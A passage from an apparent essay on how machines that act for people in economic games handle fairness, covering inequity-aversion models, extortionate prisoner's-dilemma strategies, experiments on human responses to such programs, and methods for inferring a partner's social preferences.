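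A designer could build this kind of view into a machine by having it maximise the sum minus a penalty of λ for each point of inequality. Option A then scores 18 − 6λ and option B scores 10, so the machine picks B if λ is above 4/3. With λ = 0.5 it picks A, as a moderate egalitarian would. But Parfit's objection still applies, because the score counts removing the gap as worth 3 points even if the gap bothers neither Ann nor anyone else.

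His objection has much less force against a machine that maximises Ann's utility. The α in that objective measures Ann's own dislike of being behind, so the machine need not treat inequality as bad in itself. If she would be happier with 5 each, option B is better for somebody. She loses by it only if money is all that matters to her welfare. A designer who adds a penalty for inequality without checking whether she minds it cannot use this defence.

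Parfit defended an alternative, the Priority View, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how much anybody else has. The product of payoffs works similarly, since an extra point raises it by a larger percentage when it goes to somebody with fewer points. Maximising the worse-off party's payoff is the extreme version, in which benefits to the better-off do not count at all. Neither objective rewards making both sides worse off. If Ben receives the machine's payoff, the levelling-down objection therefore favours these objectives over a penalty for inequality. If nobody receives it, Ann is the only person who could be given priority, and the case for choosing B depends entirely on whether her envy should count.

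### Should envy count?

Harsanyi thought that a person's envy should not count in deciding what is best for everyone. He lists it with sadism, resentment and malice as antisocial preferences. He would exclude these even when they are a person's true preferences, because he thought our moral obligations to each other come from general goodwill, and goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help her hurt someone else. She remains a member of the moral community, and her other preferences still count.

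*Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) starts from a similar problem. If utility is all that counts, feeding a starving man is no better than indulging his sadism when both satisfy him equally. One response is to give people rights that block the worst decisions. Goodin prefers to filter out the offending preferences before adding up the rest, and looks for reasons for doing so that the people concerned would accept. One such reason is that someone may wish she did not have a certain preference. Another is that people may agree to give up their meddlesome preferences if others do the same.

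Both reasons can apply to Ann's envy. If she is ashamed of it, the machine can set α to zero on her own authority. The second reason applies even if she isn't. Suppose that she and Ben both have an α and a β of 0.5, and have to choose between options A and B before they know who will be behind. In option A, the one who is behind has a utility of 3 and the one who is ahead has 9, an average of 6. Option B gives each of them 5. So two envious people would agree in advance to choose A, although whoever ended up behind would regret it.

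But these arguments for ignoring envy assume that it harms another person. In Harsanyi's, somebody asks for help in hurting somebody else. If nobody receives the machine's points, Ann loses 1 point under option B and nobody is hurt. Her preference may be unattractive, but the reason for excluding it no longer applies, and preference autonomy favours B provided that she knows the facts. If Ben receives the points, he loses 7 under B so that Ann can avoid being behind, and the argument for ignoring her envy is strongest. In that case, setting α to zero while keeping β gives an objective that still includes her generosity and never makes both sides poorer.

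α may also measure more than envy. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* defines them as a willingness to pay to make others worse off, and contrasts them with punishing people who break social norms. Either motive can lead someone to refuse an offer in the ultimatum game, so an α estimated from refusals may include both. Harsanyi might exclude both motives, since his list includes resentment, but punishing an insulting offer is much harder to call antisocial.

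Ignoring α can also cost Ann money when the machine bargains for her, for example in an ultimatum game over £10. With α = 0.5 she refuses any offer below a quarter of the total, so a proposer who knows this has to offer at least £2.50. If the machine sets α to zero, it accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who knows this will offer a penny. Even a machine designed to maximise only her money would therefore earn more by refusing low offers, provided the proposer knows it will. A designer who sets α to zero for choices between fixed options may still want to keep Ann's α, or a rule of refusing low offers, for bargaining.

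### Counting the same concern twice

If both Ann and Ben matter, an obvious compromise is to maximise the sum of their utilities, including any concern for fairness, but this can produce strange results. Suppose the options are 8 for Ann and 3 for Ben, or 5 each, and that Ben cares only about money. The first option pays more in total, 11 against 10, and Ann prefers it, because with β = 0.5 it is worth 5.5 to her and the equal split is worth 5. But the sum of utilities is higher for the equal split, at 5 + 5 = 10 against 5.5 + 3 = 8.5.

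The machine would choose the equal split, and Ann would lose 3 points so that Ben could gain 2. Ben's points count twice, once in his own utility and again because they reduce Ann's guilt. When she is ahead, each point for Ben adds 1.5 to the total and each point for Ann adds only 0.5. Envy has the opposite effect. If Ann has an α of 0.5 and is behind, each point for her adds 1.5 and each point for Ben adds 0.5. Maximising the sum of utilities therefore penalises Ann for being considerate and rewards her for being envious.

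The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the general objection in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished people's personal preferences, about what they themselves get, from their external preferences, about what others get. If external preferences count, a person's chance of getting what he wants depends partly on how much other people like him, which Dworkin called a form of double counting. H. L. A. Hart replied in 1979 that leaving out a preference somebody has could just as well be called undercounting.

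Harsanyi offers a way to satisfy both of them, at least partly. He accepts that a person's own utility may include preferences about others, but he leaves all such preferences out of society's utility. He had earlier excluded envy and malice, and this also excludes kindness. Ann's guilt still belongs in the objective of a machine that works only for her, because the machine maximises just one utility and so counts nothing twice. A machine meant to weigh her interests against Ben's should use what each of them gets for themselves, whether it adds those amounts or multiplies them. If the machine leaves Ann with 8, she can still give some of it to Ben.

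### What the owner wants

All of this assumes the designer is free to choose. But Ben pays for his machine, and he may not want one that gives Ann's payoff the same weight as his. In *Norms for Beneficial A.I*, Fernandes, Santos and Lopes (2022) simulated what owners would choose. Their model has 500 individuals who meet in pairs and play games with randomly generated payoffs. People see the payoffs imperfectly, while machines see them exactly and can predict what a person will do. Individuals tend to copy those who are doing better, so profitable machines spread.

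When several types of machine were available at a price, 54% of the population ended up with a selfish one and the rest had none. The owners' average payoff was 370 and everyone else's was −104, compared with an average of 149 when there were no machines. When machines were free, almost everyone got one and selfish machines again dominated, but the average payoff was only about 150 because the advantage had come from playing against people without machines, and hardly any of them were left.

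If everyone had owned a machine that maximised the sum, the average would have been 378. But these machines never spread, because each owner did better without one. Choosing an objective is therefore itself a social dilemma, in which the owners are the players and buying a selfish machine is defection.

Fernandes and colleagues also tested a compromise. This machine keeps an account of what the people it meets have received and compares it with what they would have got from a human player. While they are doing at least as well, it picks the action with the largest total from those that earn something for its owner. When they are doing worse, it considers only actions that earn something for them. In the running game, it always cooperates with a cooperator. If Ann defects, it defects too as long as the account is in her favour, because cooperating would earn Ben nothing.

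When this was the only machine on offer, about 40% of the population adopted it. Owners averaged 168 and non-owners 172, both more than the 149 they would have had without machines. The machine still lost out to selfish ones when those were available, and the researchers conclude that it would need outside regulation. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that nobody cares about fairness and that machines know exactly what everyone wants. But under any assumptions, an objective cannot help anybody if people refuse to buy machines that have it.

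If Ben collects the machine's points, he has a reason to prefer that it maximise the product of gains rather than the sum. Maximising the sum can leave him with 0 in the running game, less than the 1 he would get from mutual defection. Maximising the product rules that out, so he never does worse with the machine than he would without an agreement. But whenever Ann cooperated, a selfish machine would earn him 5 points instead of 3. He therefore needs another reason to prefer the fairer machine, such as a regulation or the prospect of dealing with Ann again.

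## What happens when a machine maximises only its own payoff?

Even a selfish machine has a reason to cooperate if it expects to deal with Ann again, because it earns more when she cooperates. But it may not have to treat her fairly. It could cooperate just often enough to make cooperating worthwhile for her, and defect the rest of the time.

### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) found a family of simple strategies that can force an unfair split in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Researchers had generally assumed for decades that no simple strategy could do this. These strategies depend only on the previous round, yet they fix a straight-line relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson call them zero-determinant strategies because the proof sets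 the determinant of a certain matrix to zero.

Some of these strategies are extortionate. Call the amount by which a player's score exceeds 1, the payoff from mutual defection, that player's surplus. An extortionate strategy makes the machine's average surplus χ times Ann's, and the designer picks χ. With χ = 3, one such strategy works like this:

| Last round | Machine's surplus | Ann's surplus | Balance (machine's − 3 × Ann's) | Chance that the machine cooperates next |
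|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the machine cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only Ann cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The machine cooperates in the next round with probability 1 + balance/26 if it has just cooperated, and with probability balance/26 if it has just defected. Each round therefore changes the machine's rate of cooperation in proportion to the balance. Over a long game that rate can't keep rising or falling, so the changes must average zero. The balance must then average zero too, so the machine's average surplus is three times Ann's.

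If Ann always cooperates, the machine cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. She averages about 1.91 and the machine about 3.73, for surpluses of 0.91 and 2.73. If she always defects, both soon earn 1 per round. Anything else she tries leaves her between 1 and 1.91, so she earns the most money by always cooperating. That also earns the machine more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Remembering more of the game than the machine does won't help her.

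As χ grows, the machine's best score approaches 4.33, but Ann's approaches 1, so she loses her reason to cooperate. When χ = 1, both players get the same surplus, and tit-for-tat is one such strategy.

Press and Dyson also simulated a partner who makes small changes to its strategy and keeps those that raise its own score. Against an extortioner with χ = 5, this partner ended up cooperating fully in every run, scoring 1.59 while the extortioner scored 3.94. An extortioner who faces such a partner can set its strategy once and leave it unchanged.

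### What extortion is worth to an envious partner

These results assume that Ann cares only about points. Suppose she also dislikes being behind, as in Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If her surplus is s, the machine's is 3s, so she is 2s behind and her utility is 1 + s − 2αs. If α is above 0.5, every point she gains by cooperating makes her worse off. She would rather both defect and get 1 each than earn the 1.91 she could get by cooperating.

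For other values of χ, she resists if α is above 1/(χ − 1). This means she cooperates only if she gets at least α/(1 + 2α) of the combined surplus, which is also the smallest share she would accept in the ultimatum game. Press and Dyson make the same comparison, writing that a player who understands that the extortioner might change its strategy faces an ultimatum, and may refuse it in the hope of better terms.

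A selfish machine could therefore earn more if it knew how envious its partner was. If Ann's α is 1, the highest χ she will tolerate is 2, which gives the machine 3.5 and her 2.25. With Nunnari and Pozzi's average α of 0.467, the limit is about 3.1. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis's highest estimate of α towards a machine was 0.12, which would let a machine set χ as high as 9 without envy alone making its partner refuse.

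### How people respond to extortionate programs

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The payoffs were those of the running game, with each point worth 10 cents, and the instructions did not say whether the opponent was a person. Some students faced an extortionate program, with χ set at 3 or 1.5. Others faced a generous program, which makes its own payoff fall further below the 3 points for mutual cooperation than its partner's does (three times as far in the strong version).

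The extortionate programs outscored their partners but earned less than the generous programs. The extortionate programs averaged 1.92 points a round with χ = 3 and 2.08 with χ = 1.5, while the generous ones averaged 2.35 and 2.37. People cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% with generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people playing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 playing generous programs.

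Money does not explain the difference, because in a long game, switching from constant defection to constant cooperation would raise a person's average payoff by 0.91 points against the strongly extortionate program and by 0.77 against the strongly generous one. Hilbe and colleagues describe withholding cooperation as costly punishment. Against strong extortion, a person who cooperated in 10% fewer rounds lost about 0.11 points a round and reduced the program's payoff by 0.29. On those figures, the punishment is worthwhile for anyone with an α above roughly 0.6.

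Reciprocity is another possible motive besides envy. Participants cooperated 81% of the time when their opponent had just cooperated and 22% of the time when it had just defected. People who reciprocate will soon be stuck in mutual defection with an extortionate program, because it opens by defecting and never cooperates after mutual defection. The strongly generous program opens by cooperating and cooperates with a probability of 36% after mutual defection, which gives the pair a chance to resume cooperating. More than half the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions, but reciprocity alone could produce much of the same pattern.

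Extortion did succeed in a later experiment. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) used the same payoffs and the two strong programs with 256 students in China. They varied whether participants knew they were playing a program and whether the game lasted at least 60 rounds or at least 500. When participants knew and the game was long, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation.

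Neither condition was enough alone. Among people who did not know they were playing a program, the generous program earned more in both short and long games. Among those who knew but played only 60 rounds, the two programs earned about the same. People seem to need a long time to learn that cooperating earns them more when the other player's strategy is partly random. In the long games, informed players' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100.

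Knowing that the opponent was a program may have mattered for two reasons. People may mind losing to a machine less than losing to a person. They may also have realised that holding out could not win them better terms, because the instructions called the opponent a fixed program. The experiment does not separate these explanations. Disclosure helped the extortioner, although it had hurt the cooperative bot that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues studied.

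The extortionate program scored 0.68 points a round more than the generous one, but its human partners lost more than it gained. Given the fixed relation between the scores, people must have averaged about 1.65 points a round against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one, a difference of 1.1.

### A learning rule that switches between two goals

A designer who wants high scores in the long run might do better with a machine that isn't trying to maximise its own score. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, compared two ways of learning a strategy. Both learners repeatedly try out small random changes to their chances of cooperating. A selfish learner keeps a change if it raises its own payoff. The alternative, "fairness-mediated team learning", keeps some changes because they raise the total and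 others because they narrow the gap between the players. The chance that it goes by the total is

ω = exp(−d²/2σ²),

where d is the current gap in payoffs and σ sets how much inequality the learner tolerates. With σ = 0.1, the value in the main simulations, it considers only the total when payoffs are equal. At a gap of 0.1 it goes by the total 61% of the time, and at a gap of 0.3 only about 1% of the time.

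In the main simulations, cooperating cost a player 1 point and gave the partner 2. Two selfish learners ended up cooperating with each other in only about 6% of 100,000 runs, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When only one learner was selfish and its partner used the other rule, most runs ended in cooperation.

The rule works because its two goals correct each other. When both players defect, their payoffs are equal, so the learner tries to raise the total and begins to cooperate occasionally. If the partner takes advantage, their payoffs diverge, and the learner tries to close the gap by cooperating less when the partner defects. It eventually reaches a strategy against which the selfish partner earns most by cooperating. A learner that aimed only to raise the total was exploited by its partner, as a machine that maximises the sum can be in the running game, while one that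 aimed only for equality ended up with equal but low payoffs.

Selfish learners never earned less than their partners in these mixed pairs, but they lost out in the population as a whole because they did so badly with each other. Selfish learning had the advantage with fewer than about 20 learning steps, and the fairer rule took over from any starting point only after about 60. McAvoy and colleagues tuned σ separately for each game, although they report similar results with a single value. The simulated partners were selfish learners, not people with their own ideas about fairness.

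For evidence about people, McAvoy and colleagues went back to the 2014 experiment. Participants facing either of the two strong programs cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85.4% of the time with the generous program and 33.3% with the extortionate one. Simulated selfish learners learned to cooperate with both, whereas simulated learners with the fairer rule did not fully cooperate with the extortioner. This is good evidence against pure selfish learning, but not for the fairer rule in particular, since people who simply reciprocate would behave similarly. McAvoy and colleagues add that the difference disappears when people know they are playing a program, but in Wang and colleagues' data it disappeared only in the 500-round games.

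### An algorithm trained to maximise its own payoff

Extortionate programs follow a formula, but most selfish machines would learn their behaviour from data. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024), in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, tested a learned one with 1,847 people online. The payoffs were 120, 90, 40 and 0, and after each round there was a 40%, 55% or 85% chance of another. Some participants played other people, some played an "imitator" that copied the choices of earlier human players, and the rest played an "optimiser" trained by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible against the imitator. Participants knew which kind of opponent they had.

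The optimiser always opened with defection in the two shorter games and with cooperation in the longest. This matches a theoretical threshold for the chance of another round that accounts for the risk of cooperating with someone who defects, although the algorithm did not use the theory. In the running game, cooperation can be an equilibrium once the chance of another round reaches 50%, but the threshold with this risk included is 60%. In the experiment, the threshold with the risk included was about 58%.

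The optimiser did not earn much, however:

| Chance of another round | Person playing a person | Imitator | Person playing the imitator | Optimiser | Person playing the optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 57 | 46 | 60 | 47 | 37 |
| 55% | 61 | 47 | 65 | 45 | 37 |
| 85% | 70 | 63 | 66 | 56 | 87 |

In the shorter games, the payoff-maximising machine earned more than its partners, who earned less than the 40 they would have got from mutual defection. But it earned only about as much as the imitator, which wasn't designed to maximise anything. In the longest game, it earned less than the imitator and far less than its own partners.

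The likely reason is that the researchers trained the optimiser against the imitator, which reproduced how people treat other people, whereas real participants knew they were facing an algorithm and treated it differently. In the longest game, only about 57% of them cooperated in their first move against the optimiser, compared with 77% against a person, even though the optimiser always cooperated first. The imitator also earned less than a person in the shortest game, 46 compared with 57, although it behaved much as people do.

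If Ben plays strangers who are all human, these figures suggest he should play in person. But participants were not told who got the algorithm's earnings, and might have been kinder to it if they had known the money was Ben's.

### Negotiators that push too hard

In a negotiation, the partner can refuse to deal. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) built agents that bargain in ordinary English over a few books, hats and balls. Each side has its own private values for the items and can earn up to 10 points, but both get nothing if they fail to agree.

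Developers usually train such an agent first to imitate human negotiators, then use reinforcement learning to maximise its score against a copy of the imitating model. Around 80% of the human dialogues in the training data ended in a deal, so the copy tends to agree to almost anything. In one example it accepted a deal worth 0 to itself and 8 to its opponent. An agent trained against this copy therefore doesn't learn that people sometimes end a negotiation without a deal.

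Chawla and colleagues tried two remedies. They gave some agents a "fair" reward, using Fehr and Schmidt's formula with α and β both set to 0.75, and varied the partner that agents trained against. About 100 people then negotiated with each of the six resulting agents.

| Agent's reward | Trained against | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal | Agent's points when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
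| Selfish | Imitation of people | 5.58 | 4.70 | 20% | 6.96 |
| Selfish | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24% | 6.88 |
| Selfish | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 10% | 6.54 |
| Fair | Imitation of people | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5% | 6.32 |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6% | 6.43 |
| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5% | 6.12 |

When selfish agents reached a deal, it was better for them on average, but failed negotiations cancelled out this advantage. Overall, the scores of selfish and fair agents did not differ by more than chance could explain. The differences were clearer for the people, who earned more with fair agents, were more satisfied with the outcome and liked the agents better.

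The selfish agent that had trained against another selfish agent did about as well as the fair ones, and its human partners earned the most. Its training partner would not concede, and every negotiation that reached 20 messages scored zero, so the agent learned to make concessions. It also found trades that suited both sides. For example, when one person cared only about the single book, the agent proposed taking the ball and two of the three hats, which earned it 7 points and the person 10.

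A selfish objective therefore need not produce selfish behaviour. An agent's behaviour depends on how its training partners respond, so a designer may be able to make it fairly considerate by changing the partners instead of the reward. This works only as long as partners punish selfishness. An agent that had learned to concede to avoid losing the deal would have no reason to concede to someone who could not walk away. Chawla and colleagues also tried training a single agent against several kinds of partner, so that it could adapt to each, but the training was unstable.

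### When selfishness pays

Maximising only its own payoff works best for a machine when its partner gains from accepting almost any terms, has time to learn this, and cannot hope to change the terms by refusing. It works badly when people would rather lose money than give in, or when the machine has learned in training to expect the wrong responses from them.

Power makes extortion easier. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, people with more power than their partners averaged 27.1 cents if they extorted and 22.1 cents if they did not. The extortioners' partners averaged 16.1 cents instead of 22.1. Players chose how to behave, so other differences between them may account for part of the gap. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that many people try to extort other people but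 succeed only in games where extortion can be part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

Ann can also push a machine that is still learning towards fairness by refusing to change her own strategy. Suppose she sticks to the strongly generous strategy from the German experiment. Against her, an extortionate machine with χ = 3 earns 2.5 points a round, one with χ = 2 earns 2.6, and the score rises towards 3 as χ falls to 1. A machine that adjusts χ to earn as much as possible will therefore end up offering an even split. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call strategies like Ann's "unbending" and describe several classes of them. Ann needs patience, because she earns only 1.5 points a round while χ is still 3, and waiting won't help if the manufacturer has permanently fixed the machine's strategy.

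If Ann also sends an extortionate machine, each machine's surplus must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both are zero. Ann and Ben then get 1 each. Owners might still choose such machines. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, people voted for representatives who mainly pursued their own subgroup's success and disregarded the risk to everyone else.

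## How can a machine learn what its partner considers fair?

A machine that maximises Ann's utility needs to know her α and β, and an extortionate machine would earn more if it knew her α. Neither can observe these weights directly, but both can observe what she does and work out which weights would have made her likely to do it.

### Working back from a choice

The designer starts by assuming a formula for Ann's utility, here Fehr and Schmidt's. If Ann knows that the machine will cooperate, cooperating gives her 5β − 2 more utility than defecting, so she prefers to defect when 5β − 2 is negative.

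People don't always choose the option they prefer, so the designer also assumes some noise. The usual assumption is the logit rule:

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−sensitivity × advantage)).

Ann chooses at random if her sensitivity is zero, and almost always picks the better option if it is very high. If the model allowed for no noise, a single mistake could lead the machine to classify her as selfish permanently.

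The machine also needs a starting belief. Suppose it assigns equal probability to her β being 0.2 or 0.5, and assumes her sensitivity is 1. If her β is 0.2, the advantage is −1 and she cooperates 27% of the time. If it is 0.5, the advantage is 0.5 and she cooperates 62% of the time. When she cooperates, Bayes' rule raises the probability that her β is 0.5 to 0.62/(0.62 + 0.27), or about 0.70. The machine starts the next round with this updated belief.

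| What Ann has done | Probability that β = 0.5 | Average β |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Cooperated once | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Cooperated twice | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Cooperated once, defected once | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Defected once | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Suppose the machine can choose between a 5–0 win for Ann and a 3–3 draw. The draw is better for her if her β is above 0.4, and because her utility is linear in β, the machine needs only its average estimate of β to choose. It would therefore start by giving her the win and switch to the draw after seeing her cooperate once. But the less fair type also cooperates 27% of the time, so a designer might want more evidence before letting the machine switch.

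The result also depends on the sensitivity. One cooperation would raise the probability of the fairer type to 0.95 if the sensitivity were 3, but to only 0.52 if it were 0.1. In practice the machine has to estimate the sensitivity along with the weights.

None of these choices reveals anything about α, because Ann is never behind when the machine cooperates. A machine that always defected would not learn much either. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to her α being 0 or 0.5. She will probably defect in both cases, so seeing her defect raises the probability that α is 0.5 to only 0.57. A much better test is the earlier choice, where she can either take 6 and leave the machine with 12, or have both get 5. If she picks 5 each, the probability rises to 0.77.

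### Varying the payoffs

A machine therefore learns faster if it sees Ann make choices on which different types disagree. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied how people themselves learn about each other from such choices. In their first experiment, 83 people watched four computer characters divide points between themselves and somebody else, and predicted what each would do next. Each character followed a fixed rule. Here is how they responded to some of the options, compared with the alternative:

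| Effect of the option on the character and on the other person | Utilitarian | Selfish | Competitive | Masochistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains 4, other gains 2 | takes it | takes it | takes it | refuses |
| Gains 2, other gains 4 | takes it | takes it | refuses | refuses |
| Loses 2, other gains 4 | takes it | refuses | refuses | takes it |
| Loses 2, other loses 4 | refuses | refuses | takes it | takes it |

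Seeing a character take the first option rules out only the masochist, and seeing it again adds nothing. The second and third options together are enough to tell all four types apart. Real people are less consistent and come in more than four types, so a machine would need more than two observations, but it would still benefit from choosing carefully which observations to make.

In the second experiment, 73 people made the choices themselves and predicted one another's. Each of the four payoffs was a random number from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible choices. Stanley and colleagues compared 476 utility formulas. The best one had seven parameters, with separate terms for altruism, envy and guilt, and an exponent that makes large amounts count more than proportionally. On average, people valued their own points about three times as much as the other person's. About 27% put a negative weight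 on the other person's points. Altruism was largely unrelated to how much people minded inequality, so a machine shouldn't infer one from the other.

According to the estimates, about 16% of people preferred to have fewer points themselves. Some of this may be carelessness, because the participants were unpaid undergraduates who lost nothing by choosing badly. Stanley and colleagues also compared the formulas using a simplified version of their model, without updating. The choice of payoffs is probably a better guide for designers than the exact formula.

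A model that gradually updates a range of possible weights fitted the participants' predictions better than models that sort people into fixed types. This suggests that people learn about each other through something like the calculation above, and so may expect a machine to revise its estimates gradually too.

### Partners who plan ahead

Stanley and colleagues used choices in which the other person could not respond. In a repeated game, Ann's choices also depend on what she expects to happen later. Suppose she is the second player in a ten-round trust game. Even if she feels no guilt, she may return money in the early rounds so that the first player keeps sending it, then keep everything at the end. A machine that ignored this planning would mistake her for a fair person until the last round.

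*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2018) presents a way to include planning in models of social exchange. Earlier analyses of the ten-round trust game could handle only two rounds of planning because the number of possible futures grows so quickly. In the model, each player is unsure how prone the partner is to guilt or envy, and forms beliefs about this from the partner's moves. A player may also consider what the partner believes about her, and what the partner thinks she believes, up to a limited depth.

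Their method samples these futures instead of listing them all. It picks a possible partner according to the player's current beliefs and simulates the rest of the game as if that guess were correct. After many simulations, it averages the results for each possible next move, and a logit rule turns these averages into probabilities of choosing each move. To learn about a real person, a researcher looks for the combination of guilt, planning horizon and depth of reasoning that makes the person's actual moves most likely.

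A machine could use the same method to estimate Ann's β, but it would have to estimate her planning horizon at the same time, because a high β and a long horizon can look much the same early in the game.

### Different motives for the same choice

Statisticians call this an identification problem, in which two explanations predict the same data. More observations help only if they include a situation in which the predictions differ. The table below shows how serious this can be in the running game. It gives the probability that each of five people cooperates, with a sensitivity of 1. In the first column, more rounds will follow, and the machine is sure to cooperate as long as the person does.

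| What moves her | Machine cooperates, more rounds to come | Machine is sure to defect | Machine cooperates, last round | A coin toss makes the machine cooperate, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt and envy (α = β = 0.5) | 62% | 3% | 62% | 62% |
| Returning kindness (k = 5) | 62% | 3% | 62% | 12% |
| The partner's points (w = 5/6) | 62% | 91% | 62% | 62% |
| Universalising (κ = 5/8) | 62% | 71% | 62% | 62% |
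| Fear of retaliation | 62% | 27% | 12% | 12% |

The last person cares only about her own points. She expects 1.25 more rounds on average and thinks the machine will defect for good if she defects once. The person who universalises asks what would happen if everyone acted as she does. She gives a weight of κ to the points she would get if the machine made the same choice as her, and a weight of 1 − κ to the points she actually gets.

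The machine cannot tell these people apart by staying in the first column, however many rounds it plays. A single defection would probably expose the person who cares about its points, and the last round might expose the one who fears retaliation. To separate guilt from reciprocity, the machine has to choose its move at random, so that the move is neither kind nor unkind. But a machine that defects to learn about Ann may take points from her and damage her trust.

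The difference matters when the machine acts on what it has learned. If it gives each person a draw instead of a win, the one who felt guilty gains half a point, while the one who feared retaliation loses 2 points.

Ann's beliefs cause a similar problem. If her α and β are both 0.5 but she is only 80% sure that the machine will cooperate, she cooperates as often as someone with a β of 0.34 who is certain it will. So a machine that overestimates her trust will underestimate her guilt. It can avoid this by moving first and letting her see its move.

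Refusals in the ultimatum game are ambiguous too, because they could reflect either inequity aversion or universalising. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) examines this question using a formula that includes α, β and κ, and reports estimates for a group as a whole in which α and κ were positive but β was zero. If that is right, some of what would be classified as guilt in a simpler model is universalising.

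Experimenters can separate some of these motives by changing the rules. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses an offer gets nothing, but the proposer still keeps the rest of the money. *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports the offers 197 people made in both this game and the ultimatum game. Out of 20 lottery tickets, they offered an average of 8.27 in the ultimatum game and 5.34 in the impunity game. Fear of losing their own share therefore seems to account for about a third of the average ultimatum offer.

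That fear affects some people more than others. In *Do As I Say, Not As I Do*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch apparently report the same experiment with a measure of SVO added. The participants it classed as non-cooperators made especially low offers in the impunity game, so strategy probably motivated their ultimatum game offers more than fairness did.

In a second experiment, 198 people received offers of only 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. They accepted 32% in the ultimatum game and 69% in the impunity game. Most of the explanations above do not easily account for the 31% of offers refused in the impunity game. Refusing cannot hurt the proposer, and it leaves the responder even further behind, so an envious person should accept. Perhaps some people refuse on principle, or want to show that they object. A machine that fitted only α and β to these refusals would have to treat them as mistakes.

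### Finding what Ann wants without estimating her weights

A machine may not need to know why Ann prefers an outcome if it can find the outcome she likes best. *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (Isa, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) describes a way to do this in a game where a person and a machine each choose a number. Both try to minimise the same score, but only the person can see it.

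The machine keeps an estimate of the best pair of numbers, one for itself and one for the person, and improves it in two steps. First, it holds its own number fixed and records the number the person settles on as the new estimate of her part. Then it lets its number move with hers, so that she can control both, and records the value she gives its number as the new estimate of its own part.

For example, suppose the person's number and the machine's number should both be 0, and the cost is half the sum of their squares. If the machine holds its number at 0.6, the person's best response is 0. If the machine's number instead moves one-for-one with hers, her best response is −0.3, which lowers the machine's number to 0.3. The machine starts the next round from 0.3, and its error halves each round if she always gives her best response.

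Isa and colleagues tested the algorithm on 80 people, who moved a mouse to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The size of the circle showed the cost. The machine started from eight different wrong estimates and converged on the right answer from all of them over ten repetitions. The algorithm also worked in three harder versions with 20 people each, in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers.

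The researchers chose the cost function in these experiments, and it had nothing to do with fairness. But the machine never used its formula, so in principle the function could include Ann's envy and guilt. A machine that divided money with her could propose a split, let her adjust it, and learn where she stops.

Some of the mathematics would not carry over. The analysis assumes a smooth, quadratic cost, but Fehr and Schmidt's formula has a sharp corner at equality. Someone with that utility who divides a fixed sum takes everything if her β is below 0.5 and splits the sum equally if β is above 0.5, so a tiny change in β can switch her from one to the other. The running game also has only two moves, so there is nothing to adjust gradually.

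The algorithm also learns only the best point, not the reasons for it, so it can't predict what Ann would want if the payoffs changed. If the machine also serves Ben, its designer might want to leave out Ann's envy but keep her guilt, which the algorithm can't do. And it assumes that only her cost matters.

### People give machines different instructions from the ones they follow

All these methods assume that Ann has one set of preferences. But people behave differently when they programme a machine in advance than when they play directly. In the two experiments by de Melo and colleagues, some participants played directly, while others told a computer agent beforehand what to do. The agents only followed these instructions.

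| | Playing directly | Programming an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average offer, out of 20 tickets | 6.39 | 7.22 |
| Offers of 2 or 3 tickets accepted | 62% | 39% |

Across the ultimatum and impunity games combined, people who programmed an agent made more generous offers and were stricter about the offers they received. In a third experiment, people who decided in advance without an agent also showed more concern for fairness, so the effect seems to come more from planning ahead than from using a machine. In a fourth, people negotiating through an agent were less likely to concede to a tough opponent or to reach a deal.

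The same researchers later found a similar effect in a social dilemma about driving. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played in groups of four for ten rounds. When their simulated cars stopped, they could leave the air conditioning on for comfort or turn it off to save energy. Those who programmed their cars in advance turned it off more often than those who decided on the spot, regardless of how selfish they rated themselves.

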